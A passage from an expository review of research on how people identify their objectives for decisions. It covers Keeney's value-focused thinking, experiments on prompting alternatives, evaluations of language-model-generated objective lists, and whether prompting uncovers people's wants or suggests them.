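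Keeney's solution is to stop at objectives that the decision at hand can largely control. The summary of *Value-Focused Thinking* gives the example of choosing what to eat for dinner. "Eat something healthy" is a more useful objective than "improve my quality of life", which is too broad to help anyone choose a meal because many things besides dinner affect it.

An analyst who asks why an objective matters also has to notice when the answer is a broader objective that includes it, rather than an end it helps achieve. For example, people care about preventing child deaths in car accidents because they care about preventing all deaths in car accidents, and the first objective is part of the second. Keeney would keep the narrower objective as a more detailed version of the broader one, partly because it prompts different ideas. Someone thinking about children is more likely to think of child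 seats.

### Listing alone before talking

When a decision involves several people, Keeney asks each person separately for their objectives. He argues that people who list objectives together anchor on what others have already said, so the group covers a narrower range.

*Value-focused brainstorming* (Keeney, 2012) applies the same principle to creating alternatives. In ordinary brainstorming, people sit around a table and call out ideas. Keeney instead begins the session with an explicit list of the objectives that a good idea should achieve, then has everyone create alternatives alone before any group discussion.

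In the diabetes study by LaNoue and colleagues, group sessions produced more outcomes than individual interviews did. This seems to conflict with Keeney's advice that people work alone first, but it doesn't refute it, because his participants also talk to one another afterward. The result suggests that the discussion is worth keeping and that combining lists from separate interviews may not be enough.

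Participants in Aubert and colleagues' workshop also start by working individually, each writing a wish list of objectives for managing wastewater. They then play a card game in groups of three or four. Each player represents a rural municipality of about 3,000 people with an aging treatment plant, and competes to assign employees to residents' requests.

The requests appear on 64 "situation cards". Each card has a short story about a resident on one side and an objective, such as recovering more phosphorus, on the other. The objective side also describes how well one way of treating wastewater achieves it. Players update their wish lists after every round. At the end they write a final list and rank its items.

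The researchers tried the workshop in November 2019 with ten students from Uppsala University in Sweden. They had planned more sessions and a comparison group, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented both. The pilot could therefore show that people can play the game, but not that it improves their lists.

The students rated the group atmosphere at 6.03 out of 7, although they all found the rules hard to learn. One said the reading was "bad for the game, but good for the purpose of the game". Aubert and colleagues concluded that a looser, more playful format with fewer rules might suit stakeholders better.

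Even with a larger sample, longer lists after the game would be hard to interpret. The cards have objectives printed on them, so playing is partly a way of reading a master list a few items at a time. The researchers therefore planned an experiment with a comparison group that would get the same information on printed sheets. They estimated that it would need about 80 people. It would show whether playing the game adds anything to reading the information, but not whether either is better than Keeney's interview.

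### Starting from values or from alternatives

Keeney's main claim is that people should think about values before alternatives. León (1999), in *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking*, tested this claim in two studies. In the first, two groups built a structure of objectives for the same decision problem, with 14 independent assessments per group.

*Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management* (Selart and Johansen, 2011) describes a study by León that compared two groups. One group defined all the objectives a solution should meet before suggesting solutions, while the other suggested solutions first and then named objectives. According to Selart and Johansen, León found that starting with objectives covered more aspects of the problem and produced more alternatives, of more varied kinds.

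Fatigue can't explain why the second group came up with fewer alternatives, because they worked on those first, while they were fresh. But the groups were small, so the result needed repeating.

### Objectives as prompts for alternatives

People who overlook an objective can fail to think of good alternatives. In an interview with Awesome at Your Job, Keeney describes someone who wants to get to know another person over dinner but picks a restaurant that is too noisy for conversation. If they had realized they wanted a good conversation, they would have rejected that restaurant and looked for somewhere quiet that also served food.

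In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) studied how well people create alternatives for important personal decisions. In the first of five studies, they examined decisions where the full set of good alternatives isn't obvious. People identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they overlooked were on average as good as the ones they found. This closely resembles what Bond and colleagues had found for objectives.

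If an alternative's quality doesn't affect whether people think of it, they will miss their best alternative more than half the time. The loss may still be small. Suppose the values of ten alternatives follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and about two thirds of values between 40 and 60. The best of the ten would average 65.4, and the best of five chosen at random would average 61.6. Someone who thinks of only five would lose 3.8 points on average, because the second- or third-best alternative is often nearly as good as the best. The loss is greater when one alternative is much better than the rest.

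In the other four studies, Siebert and Keeney used objectives to prompt people for alternatives. The prompts increased both the number and the quality of the alternatives people created.

Keeney recommends taking the objectives one at a time and asking what would improve performance on each alone. Thinking about the commute, the job seeker could come up with moving closer to work, working from home or starting later to avoid the crowds. Thinking about security would produce different ideas, such as negotiating a longer notice period. The summary of *Value-Focused Thinking* adds a second round in which people look for alternatives that do well on two objectives at once.

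### One objective at a time

Butler, Scherer and Reiter-Palmon (2003), in *Effects of Solution Elicitation Aids and Need for Cognition*, tested whether it matters how people see the objectives. They gave 120 undergraduates a story about Carol, a junior lawyer who turned down a romantic advance from a senior partner, who then began criticizing her in front of others and giving her less desirable work. The students wrote as many solutions as they could.

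Carol had two conflicting objectives: ending the harassment and keeping a good working relationship with the firm. Some students saw both at once, some saw neither, and the rest saw the first, wrote solutions, then saw the second and wrote more.

The researchers rated each solution from 0 to 3 on how likely it was to achieve each of the two objectives, and called it effective if it scored at least 2 on both. Students who saw the objectives one at a time wrote more solutions, more kinds of solutions and more effective solutions than either of the other groups.

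But those students were also the only ones asked twice to write as many solutions as they could, so some of the benefit may come from the second attempt. A second look alone helped Bond and colleagues' internship students only a little, adding about half an objective each, but Carol's problem was a different task. A fourth group that got two attempts without seeing any objectives would have shown how much the second attempt contributed.

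Students who saw both objectives at once had only one attempt, so they are easier to compare with those who saw neither. They didn't write reliably more solutions, or reliably more that were effective. But they wrote fewer solutions that achieved one objective and failed on the other, and a larger share of their solutions were effective. Seeing the objectives thus improved the mix of solutions, but it increased the number of good ones only when people worked in two rounds. Butler and colleagues' conclusion that their results "convincingly demonstrate" that objectives improve the generation of solutions is therefore too strong.

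Butler and colleagues also measured how much each student enjoys thinking hard. Among students who saw no objectives, those who enjoy it more came up with more kinds of solutions (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation fell to 0.23 when students saw the objectives one at a time and to 0.01 when they saw both together. Objectives may therefore help most when people would otherwise make little effort. This evidence is tentative because the researchers found the pattern using a looser statistical test than usual.

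### Novices and experts

Siebert (2016), in *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, found that experience and prompting with objectives each improved the quality of people's alternatives. Prompting helped experienced people no less than novices, even though experienced people should already know what to look for. In some contexts, prompting could make up for a lack of experience, and it works immediately.

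People who were prompted considered more objectives while creating alternatives, and this accounted for part of their improvement. The finding supports Keeney's explanation of why prompts work, although people who considered more objectives may also have been trying harder.

Butler and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment by Butler and Scherer, in which objectives helped experts more than novices to produce high-quality solutions. The explanation was that experts have more relevant knowledge to recall when they see an objective. The two studies differ on who benefits more, but neither suggests that experts can do without prompts.

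### Employees who had fewer ideas

Selart and Johansen got a different result. They recruited 70 human resources employees from a large Swedish organization, and 65 completed the study. The employees had 40 minutes to think of ways for their workplace to save 20,000 Swedish crowns (about £1,500) over the coming year. Half also received a list of seven goals from local politicians, such as balancing the budget, maintaining employees' motivation and creating a better creative climate.

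Employees with the goals produced about 12.1 ideas on average, compared with about 17.4 for those without them. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Selart and Johansen report standard deviations of just over 2, but those figures match their statistical test only if they are standard errors. In that case, the number of ideas typically varied by about 9 from one employee to another, and the true gap could be anywhere from about one idea to ten.

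The ideas from employees with goals scored 4.38 out of 5 for innovativeness, compared with 3.42 for the other ideas. Selart and Johansen conclude that value-focused thinking improves the quality of ideas even when it reduces their number.

The ratings probably did not measure quality. The goals group's ideas included "increase leadership quality", "focus on creativity and enthusiasm" and "expand personnel health programmes". The first two nearly repeat the politicians' goals, and the third would probably cost money. Employees without goals suggested more fees and fewer staff benefits, which are duller ideas but would save £1,500. The researchers rated the ideas without seeing which group each came from, but they could often have guessed from differences like these.

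Selart and Johansen suggest that the employees were using an unfamiliar method and ran out of time. The goals may also have worked as constraints, with people rejecting ideas that conflicted with any of the seven. A comparison with the other experiments fits this explanation:

| Study | Where the objectives came from | How people used them | Effect on number of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| León | The participants | Listed them, then suggested solutions | More |
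| Butler and colleagues | The researchers (two objectives) | One at a time, with a round of ideas for each | More |
| Butler and colleagues | The researchers (two objectives) | Both together | No reliable difference |
| Selart and Johansen | Local politicians (seven goals) | All together | Fewer |

People came up with more alternatives when they wrote their own objectives or considered them one at a time, and fewer when they had to keep seven of someone else's objectives in mind. The studies differed in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive. But the Swedish result is little evidence for or against Keeney's method, in which people work out their own objectives and then use each one separately. Selart and Johansen acknowledge that León's participants created their own objectives and that practical difficulties prevented this in their own study.

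### Do people choose better?

Keeney points out that nobody can choose an alternative better than the best one they have considered, so better alternatives should lead to better decisions. But these experiments measured the alternatives people created, and people can still choose badly from a good set.

Bond and colleagues had no direct evidence in 2008 that missing objectives make choices worse. They relied on Nutt's research on firms and on the judgment of other decision researchers. For example, they quoted Payne and colleagues, who wrote in 1999 that poor choices often occur because people use objectives that they wouldn't, on reflection, consider the most critical.

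Kusumastuti and John later studied how leaving out objectives affects decisions, using existing decision analyses from fields such as energy planning, conservation and disaster management. They compared models that used all the original objectives with models that used only some, checking whether the top choice changed, how much value was lost and how the ranking of alternatives shifted. The correlation between scores on different objectives was one of the main factors that determined how much damage the omissions did.

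A simple model shows why correlation matters. Suppose someone compares two alternatives but has listed only half of their objectives. All the objectives have equal weight, and the scores follow a bell curve. Let ρ be the correlation between an alternative's total score on the listed half and its total score on the missing half. The chance that the partial list picks the alternative that is better overall is:

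P = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin √((1 + ρ)/2)

If the two halves are unrelated (ρ = 0), the person picks the better alternative 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If alternatives that do well on one half usually do well on the other (ρ = 0.8), the figure rises to 90%, because performance on the listed objectives predicts performance on the missing ones. If alternatives that do well on one half usually do badly on the other (ρ = −0.8), it falls to 60%.

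Important decisions may often resemble the last case. Keeney notes that once people have eliminated the inferior alternatives, they almost always have to accept less on one objective to get more on another. For example, job A paid more, but job B had the shorter commute and better security.

Mistakes are more frequent when objectives conflict, but each one tends to lose less value, because an alternative that is better on one half of the objectives and worse on the other is close to its rival overall. In this model, the average loss is about the same at ρ = −0.8 as at ρ = 0, and about a quarter as large at ρ = 0.8. Counting how often a partial list changes the top choice can therefore exaggerate the harm, so it is useful that Kusumastuti and John also measured the value lost.

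Calculations like these use the full list as the standard and assume that people apply their weights consistently. They can't show whether someone ends up happier with their job after Keeney's interview. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people facing a real decision, randomly assign them to an interview or no help, and ask them a year later how the decision turned out.

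## Language models as a source of objectives

In the Swiss wastewater survey, a prepared list of objectives helped people far more than any other prompt. Few personal decisions come with such a list, but a language model can write one for almost any decision in about a minute. Its usefulness depends on whether it includes the objectives people miss. Simon and Siebert tested how complete lists written by language models are.

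### Six decisions that experts had already analyzed

The researchers took six papers from the journal *Decision Analysis* in which experienced analysts had worked out the objectives for an organization or a public policy. They gave a language model two prompts for each decision. The simple prompt, which a layperson might write, asked in one sentence for a set of objectives, each starting with "maximize" or "minimize". The detailed prompt added Keeney's nine properties of a good set and told the model to leave out means objectives. Both prompts described the decision in different words from the paper to make the model less likely to repeat the published objectives.

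Simon and Siebert each rated the 12 sets on all nine properties, from 1 to 7, and their ratings agreed closely. At least one author of each original paper then reviewed the scores. In one case the researchers raised the completeness scores because an author told them that the missing objectives were relatively unimportant.

The model did well on properties that people can judge one objective at a time, with median scores of 6.25 for understandable and 5 for controllable, measurable and operational. It did badly on properties of the whole set, with medians of 2.75 for complete and decomposable, 3 for nonredundant and 2 for concise. It also scored only 3 for essential, because many objectives weren't needed to compare the alternatives. Nearly every prompt produced 20 ungrouped objectives, many of which were means to other objectives. For automated driving, for example, the model listed "minimize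 response time", which matters mainly because a faster response makes the car safer.

One of the decisions was how to prepare large buildings for evacuation. Both prompts produced 20 objectives, and both sets scored 1.5 for completeness. Neither set covered the operation of the property, the risks to emergency responders or the effects on friends and relatives. Someone using either list to compare two evacuation plans could miss that one requires more firefighters to enter a burning building.

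| Decision | What the model left out | Completeness, simple prompt | Completeness, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building evacuation | Property operations, risks to responders, effects on friends and relatives | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Assessing junior soldiers | Motivation, resilience, confidence, self-esteem, work ethic (simple prompt) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Military energy use | Little | 6 | 5.5 |
| Cybersecurity | All but one general objective about the harm from incidents (simple prompt) | 1.5 | 3 |
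| Automated driving | Speed, comfort | 2 | 2 |
| Early drug development | Reducing the economic cost to society | 5 | 5 |

Scores varied widely around the median of 2.75. Simon and Siebert suggest that the model did well on military energy because the published objectives came from public documents, which it had probably seen in training. If so, that score is weak evidence of how the model would do on a decision nobody has written about.

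The scoring treats the experts' set as the right answer. If the model had listed a worthwhile objective that the experts had missed, it would have earned nothing for completeness and might have lost points for including something inessential. The study also had no group of ordinary people writing lists without help, so it shows how far the model fell short of professional analysts but not whether it did better than most people would. The only evidence on that is Keeney's comment on the two evacuation lists. He wrote that both were "better than most individuals could create", but that neither was fit for a proper analysis, because only fundamental objectives should be used to compare alternatives.

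### What better prompts improved

The detailed prompt made little difference. It raised 15 of the 54 scores, ten of them by only half a point, and lowered six. The model largely failed to follow the instruction to leave out means objectives.

Simon and Siebert then tried two more techniques on the cybersecurity and drug development decisions. Step-by-step guidance added Keeney's techniques for thinking of objectives, such as the wish list. In critique and revision, the researchers pointed out faults in the model's first set of objectives, taking care not to reveal the intended answer, and asked for a new set. The table compares the detailed prompt alone with the detailed prompt plus both techniques.

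| Property | Cybersecurity, detailed prompt | Cybersecurity, both techniques added | Drug development, detailed prompt | Drug development, both techniques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Essential | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Decomposable | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Nonredundant | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Concise | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |

The techniques made the sets much tidier, mostly by removing objectives that didn't belong, and left only six in each. But they did little to find missing objectives. Completeness rose by just one point for cybersecurity and fell by half a point for drug development.

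A short, neat list is useful to an analyst who is about to score alternatives, but less useful to someone who wants to know what they have forgotten. For them, an untidy list of 20 may be better than a neat list of six, because they can quickly cross out duplicates but can't select an objective that is missing. Critique and revision also requires someone trained in decision analysis to provide the critique.

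All the scored sets came from GPT-4o Mini, a small model that was already far from the best available in early 2025. The announcement by the publisher, INFORMS, *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2, which makes the test sound broader than it was. Simon and Siebert ran some of the prompts on other models and found broadly the same pattern, but did not score the results.

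Nobody appears to have repeated the scoring with a model released in 2026. Current models would probably do better at leaving out means objectives when told to, since that mostly requires following instructions. It is harder to guess how much more complete their lists would be.

### No answer key for one person

Simon and Siebert studied organizations because individuals' preferences vary too much to establish a credible reference list of objectives for a personal decision. In other fields, researchers can at least check a model's final answer. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) had models answer legal questions by choosing criteria, comparing them in pairs to get weights, and scoring the possible answers. GPT-4o Mini got 73.3% right with ordinary prompting and 81.7% when several AI agents divided these steps among themselves,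 a difference of about five correct answers out of 60. Two smaller models did worse with some versions of the method.

Even there, usable human criteria were hard to obtain. Han and colleagues asked small groups of law students to choose and weight criteria for the same questions, but had to discard 12 of the 20 results as invalid or inconsistent.

For a personal decision, the only standard is the person's own judgment of each item. The first of the 2008 student studies suggests how well a good general list can do by that standard. On average, the master list contained 13.6 of the 15.4 objectives a student held, or about 88%. But the average student considered slightly less than half of its items relevant.

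A student who copied out the whole master list would have had nearly all of their own objectives, mixed with an equal number that belonged to other people. Students identified their own by ticking the ones that applied to them. People would probably need to do the same with a list from a language model. The obvious experiment would be to use such a list as the master list and compare it with one compiled by researchers.

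The closest thing to a trial on a personal decision is informal. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025) played the part of a buyer in Slovenia who wanted an electric car for up to €35,000. They asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek to suggest criteria, then to build a full decision model, find cars and rank them. The researchers, who have decades of experience with this kind of model, judged the results themselves, without a reference list of criteria.

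DeepSeek produced 22 criteria under eight headings, including charging speed, cargo space, warranty and resale value. Bohanec and colleagues call this the most important contribution that language models make to such decisions, and say it can save days or even weeks of work.

However, the list has the same faults that Simon and Siebert found. It includes range, battery size and energy consumption as separate criteria, although a car's range is roughly its battery size divided by its consumption. A buyer who scored all three would count much the same benefit twice. DeepSeek also left out the car's looks, seat comfort and crash protection. Comfort was missing from GPT-4o Mini's objectives for automated driving too.

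The chatbots did worse in the later stages. ChatGPT built a model that used decision rules but then evaluated the cars with a weighted average, using weights nobody had asked for. In another session, it added up a score incorrectly. These were models from the spring of 2025, and newer ones should make fewer such mistakes.

Bohanec and colleagues also warn that the preferences a chatbot suggests are generalizations from its training sources, so the buyer has to check them and ask for changes. A more capable model could write a better list for car buyers in general, but it would still have no information about a particular buyer's narrow garage or carsickness in the back seat unless the buyer mentioned them.

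*CritLens* (2026), a system for people who use reviews to make choices, treats the criteria a model generates as a starting point and helps users find gaps and remove criteria the model has made up.

Another approach is to start from what people have already said. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) describes a tool that extracts stated requirements from interviews about what people need from new software, and infers unstated ones. It also links the requirements to the relevant passages so that people can check their source. In a preliminary evaluation, two experts at the security company eSentire judged how useful the requirements inferred from twelve interviews were. A requirement can be useful to a developer even if the interviewee didn't want it, so the next step would be to ask the interviewees whether they wanted the inferred requirements.

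*LAMDA* applies a similar idea to decisions under risk. Its workflow turns a written description into a diagram of the choices, uncertainties and values involved. This led to better decisions than language models alone. *LAMDA* also tried the workflow on discussions among disease control experts about a hypothetical pandemic. People still need to review and refine the resulting diagrams.

### Longer lists and the choices that follow

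A chatbot that reminds people of considerations they would have missed might help them choose better. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* reports an experiment in which 348 people with experience making business strategy decisions watched pitches from two startups, listed the pros and cons of each, and predicted which would succeed. Some had help from a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

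The researchers sorted the pros and cons into ten categories for each startup, or 20 in all. Without a time limit, people working alone covered 4.10 of them on average, and people with the chatbot covered 9.42. Those working alone mostly thought about customers, with 17% of their points about other matters, such as costs and competitors, compared with 42% for people with the chatbot. When people had only three minutes per startup, the chatbot helped much less, raising the average from 3.23 categories to 4.15.

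The comparison favors the chatbot because the researchers had instructed it to give pros and cons based on the same strategic criteria they later used for scoring. A printed page with the ten category names might have produced some of the same increase, so the result is weaker evidence of a cure for narrow thinking than it first appears.

The broader lists did not lead to reliably better predictions. Without a time limit, 66% of people with the chatbot picked the right startup, compared with 62% of those without it. Each group had fewer than 90 people, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 18. Everyone also judged the same pair of startups, and a different pair might have given a different result.

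People who used the chatbot also felt more overloaded with information, and they felt less ownership of the list of pros and cons, by about half a standard deviation. The loss of ownership may not matter for a prediction about startups, because the answer doesn't depend on who thought of the reasons. But in a personal decision, people have less reason to act on objectives they don't regard as their own.

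### Why people should write their own list first

Simon and Siebert recommend using a model alongside people, in four steps:

1. People brainstorm objectives on their own. Separately, the model produces a set from a detailed prompt.
2. People merge the two sets. If an objective appears in only one of them, they keep it only if it is essential and does not repeat another.
3. The model rewords the individual objectives to make them clearer and easier to measure. People then group similar objectives and combine any that can't be judged separately.
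4. People check whether the final set captures what matters in the decision, and go back to an earlier step if it doesn't.

The division of labor is based on the model's scores, which were high for individual objectives and low for whole sets. Simon and Siebert think organizations will probably need a trained analyst for several of the steps, but that individuals can benefit from the procedure without one.

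They demonstrate it on the military energy decision, using a human list of nine objectives, which they invented, and a model's list of 12. Six objectives appeared on both lists in some form. The researchers also kept one objective that was only on the human list, using less energy, and two that were only on the model's, protecting the supply from attack and reducing the logistical burden. After rewording and merging, they had six objectives, all corresponding to something on the human list. The model therefore contributed better wording and some detail but no wholly new objective. Because the human list was invented, the example can't show how often that would happen in practice.

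Merging the lists could also remove objectives that matter to an individual. "Minimize political friction" was on the human list but not on the merged one. An analyst can reasonably decide that a defense department doesn't need this objective for its energy decisions. In a personal decision, an objective should stay on the list if the person cares about it, which only that person can judge.

People should brainstorm before they see the model's list because they might anchor on what they read. Keeney has members of a group list their objectives alone for the same reason. One reason to take this risk seriously is that sample objectives failed to help business students.

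A trial with 305 MBA students provides more direct evidence about language models. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports that students who had a model's help came up with more alternatives for a strategic problem. Their alternatives were less strategically focused when the model helped while they were still defining the problem, but not when it helped only with generating and evaluating ideas. The researchers think early help anchored how students saw the problem, although they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. The trial measured alternatives, so it provides only indirect evidence about objectives.

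A model may affect people's priorities even if it only asks questions and lists considerations. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where their partner doesn't want to live. Most first talked to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten minutes. Every conversation opened with the same request for the main considerations, and the researchers told the models not to recommend anything or promote any values. The rest read a fixed AI-written summary of considerations already in the dilemma.

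Afterward, everyone rated how much they resembled descriptions of people with various values, on a scale from 1 to 6. Compared with those who had read the summary, people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal values, especially achievement and status, relative to social ones such as caring for others. The difference was between 0.31 and 0.43 points, depending on the model. It had almost disappeared by the next task, which people did without AI.

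Rahman and colleagues did not have anyone discuss the dilemma with another person, so the shift may come from discussing a dilemma at all rather than from anything specific to language models. Participants were also advising strangers, not making their own decisions. But even a temporary shift matters if people write their objectives right after the conversation. If they also write a list beforehand, they can compare the two and reconsider any objective that has moved up or down.

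## Whether prompting uncovers wants or suggests them

Suppose a student leaves "allows me to meet interesting people" off their own list of internship objectives, then ticks it on the master list. The student may have wanted this all along and failed to think of it, or may have got the idea from the list and agreed because it sounded reasonable. Bond and colleagues count the tick as an omission, but the student would tick the objective in either case.

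If the list reminds people of objectives they already have, a longer one brings them closer to what they want. If it suggests objectives to them, the ones they end up with depend on who wrote the list. The same is true of a list from a language model.

### Wants that were already there

People forget things they care about. A parent who leaves "close to my son's school" off a list of requirements for a house already had that wish before reading it on a real estate agent's form. In Tulving and Pearlstone's memory experiment, students recalled many more words once they saw category names. The researchers knew that the students had heard those words minutes earlier, so they could tell that the cues were uncovering memories. Nobody has a similar record of a person's objectives, but people could fail to recall them in the same way.

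People may also struggle to express some wants on a blank page. *In Search of Value Literacy* argues that standard survey questions are poorly suited to expressing certain environmental values, especially ethical ones. Tasks built on stories and images helped people express a broader range of values unrelated to cost or usefulness. But a moving story could also create a feeling instead of revealing one that people already had.

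### Wants formed on the spot

*Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, a 1991 article by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes a range of positions on whether people have answers ready when asked what they value. At one extreme, they have an answer to any such question, and a researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other, they have settled answers only to familiar questions and must work out the rest from a few basic values when asked.

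The main evidence that people work out preferences on the spot comes from asking them for the same preference in two ways. In the best-known case, people consider one bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer bet but demand more money to sell the riskier one. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist if equivalent ways of measuring them rank the options differently. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, conclude that measuring preferences is closer to helping people build a set of values than to uncovering an existing one.

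People can form an objective on the spot thoughtfully and sincerely. A student who reads "provides a structured program for learning and training" might remember feeling lost in a previous job, decide that structure matters, and sincerely rate the objective 7 out of 9, despite not having had it the day before.

The experiments with bets are strong evidence that people construct the weights they put on things, but weaker evidence that they acquire new objectives, because someone who prices two bets inconsistently wants money in both cases.

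### Listed answers in surveys

Survey researchers have measured how much a list can change people's answers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. Some voters answered in their own words, while others heard five issues and could choose one or name something else.

| Answer | No list | Five issues listed |
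|---|---|---|
| The economy | 35% | 58% |
| An issue not among the five | 43% | 8% |

Forgetting probably doesn't explain most of this difference. The election took place during a financial crisis, and few voters can have needed reminding about the economy. Some probably settled for a listed answer that was close enough to their own. This effect should be weaker with a master list, because students could tick as many items as they liked without giving up any of their own objectives.

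However, the answers people volunteer may be no better a guide to what matters to them than the answers they give from a list. KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* reports that foreign policy came third among the issues voters volunteered, at 18%, but seventh of nine when voters were given a list. An issue in the news may come to mind easily without being a priority.

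Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey. According to Pew Research Center, this is more common among less educated and less informed people, and when an interviewer is present. Business students filling in a form alone should be less prone to it than most. But they had to tick every item that applied on the master list, a format Pew generally avoids because people answer more accurately when they have to choose an answer for each item.

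Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone answers open questions, and that the few who don't seem uninterested in the question rather than unable to answer. This doesn't show that people leave out objectives because they don't care about them. Geer looked at who answered at all, and someone can answer readily and still leave out half of what matters to them.

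### What the student studies can rule out

The internship students gave a low rating to the bogus objective, mentoring other employees, so they didn't call everything important. But that rating does little to show whether prompting reminded them of objectives they already had or suggested new ones, because few interns expect to do that and people adopt a suggestion only if it's plausible.

The baseline objective, improving communication skills, is more useful because it was plausible and on the master list. Only 5 of the 28 students ticked it, so if students ticked unwanted items at a fixed rate, that rate was probably not far above 18%. The average student ticked 7.9 of the roughly 22 listed items that matched nothing they had written. At a rate of 18%, about three of those ticks would be for objectives the student didn't want, and five would be genuine. The share of objectives that students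 generated themselves would then rise from 46% to about 59%, which is still a large shortfall.

This estimate is rough because it comes from one item and 28 people. It also assumes that all unwanted items are equally likely to be ticked, when an appealing one like "is enjoyable to do" would surely get more empty ticks than a dull one.

The students rated their objectives about five days after ticking them, so passing enthusiasm is unlikely to explain the high ratings, though a lasting change of mind could. The e-mail asking for the ratings also listed the objectives again, so students were judging the same suggestions a second time rather than recalling what they wanted.

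The best evidence that people forget objectives is that they add more without being shown a list. In the 2010 experiment, internship students who read a warning about incomplete lists, but were shown no objectives, added nearly three each, and these were about as important as their original ones. But the students might have worked out some of them on the spot after reading that there were more to find.

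By the earlier estimate, the most effective prompt recovered a little over a third of the objectives that internship students had missed. Suggestion therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, though it could still explain a good part of the rest.

### A conversation that shifted priorities

People's stated priorities can change within minutes, even when nobody is trying to change them. In the September 2026 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people who discussed a dilemma with a language model gave more weight to personal values on a questionnaire afterward than people who read a fixed text. Fifty people discussed it with each of three models, and another 50 read the text. Everyone also answered the questionnaire after an earlier dilemma and a later one, both without AI help.

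At first, all four groups gave slightly more weight to social values than to personal ones. After the conversations, the three groups that had talked to a model leaned slightly toward personal values. They shifted between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations more than the readers did, which is about as large as the effects of experiments meant to change people's values. Ratings for caring about others barely fell.

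The third dilemma took about six minutes, and by the end the groups hardly differed from the readers. The conversations probably changed what people were thinking about more than what they wanted from life. An influence that fades this fast can't explain the ratings students gave after five days, unless seeing the objectives again revived it.

The experiment can't show that the conversation itself caused the shift. People who talked to a model spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the readers did, and the extra thinking time may have contributed. The readers also saw AI-written text, so the comparison measures only what a conversation adds to reading.

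Participants' opinions of the model did not predict how far their values shifted, so someone who distrusts a chatbot may still be influenced by it. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, by a separate method, or again later.

### Learning about an unfamiliar decision

People are most likely to form objectives on the spot when a decision is new to them. In *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?*, Aubert, Schmid and Lienert (2023) surveyed 769 Swiss adults about how a rural municipality should treat its wastewater, excluding anyone who already knew much about the subject. They explained ten objectives and six alternatives to the respondents, then helped them weight the objectives.

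The researchers compared a plain survey with a game in which people ran for mayor, each with and without "learning loops." In these loops, people weighted the objectives by two methods, saw how the results compared, and could revise their answers.

People learned a little, with average scores rising by 1.5 points out of 10 on a test about the objectives and by 0.6 out of 6 on a test about the alternatives. About 15% did worse on the objectives test at the end than at the start. The game and the loops each added roughly half a point or less to the gain on the objectives test, but people who went through the loops felt that they had learned less than those who didn't.

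The results on preferences are harder to interpret. On average, people said they had learned a "fair" amount about their own preferences. One wrote that they had never thought about their preferences on wastewater, and another hadn't realized that planners should consider how attractive the toilets are. For people like these, the survey was supplying objectives.

The game's story may also have suggested some objectives. Players met characters who each championed one objective, and some players forgot they were supposed to give their own preferences. About 7% of players commented on public acceptance or conflicting opinions, compared with 1.5% of people who used the plain survey.

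Asking people to think again did not always help. Of the 372 people who went through the loops, 40 weighted all the objectives nearly equally or put nearly all the weight on one. Only two of the other 397 people did so. Some of the 40 may have been tired, since people found the loops more demanding.

Aubert and colleagues assumed that people construct their preferences, so they did not test this against the alternative. They measured preference construction only after the survey, with questions that they say need improvement. They had no record of what people wanted beforehand, so they can't tell how much the survey changed those preferences.

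### Helping people form considered objectives

Weber and Johnson take a middle position in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*. They argue that people build their preferences from memories, rather than inventing them from scratch each time or keeping them fixed. The result depends on what people ask themselves first and what is easiest to recall.

In one experiment that Weber and Johnson describe, an online shop used a background of blue sky and clouds to bring comfort to mind. Shoppers who saw it were more likely to choose a comfortable couch over a cheaper one. They presumably liked comfort already, but the background made it matter more to their choice. Other researchers have failed to reproduce several well-known experiments of this kind, so the size of such effects is uncertain.

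On this view, the student who ticked "allows me to meet interesting people" may have enjoyed interesting company for years without considering it an objective in choosing an internship until they saw it on the list.

If people partly build their objectives, how they do it matters. Payne and colleagues propose a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding faults in the process, and add that the code should depend on the purpose. A company predicting what shoppers will buy might want to reproduce the time pressure of a real shop. An analyst helping someone choose a career should give them time and raise considerations they would not think of alone.

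*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* tried to apply the code with two managers of oyster habitats. Its procedure has people practice the methods on a familiar decision before using them on the real one. The managers' final weights appeared to be free of a known bias toward the most prominent objective, which is encouraging, but only two people took part.

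The middle position gives people another reason to write their own list before reading a prepared one. They then have a record of what they thought before anyone made suggestions, and can ask whether they would defend each later addition.

Two careful procedures might lead the same person to different objectives. Those who believe the person had definite wants all along would say at least one result was wrong. Others, who believe people construct their wants, would let the person compare the results and settle on one.

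### Tests that could separate the explanations

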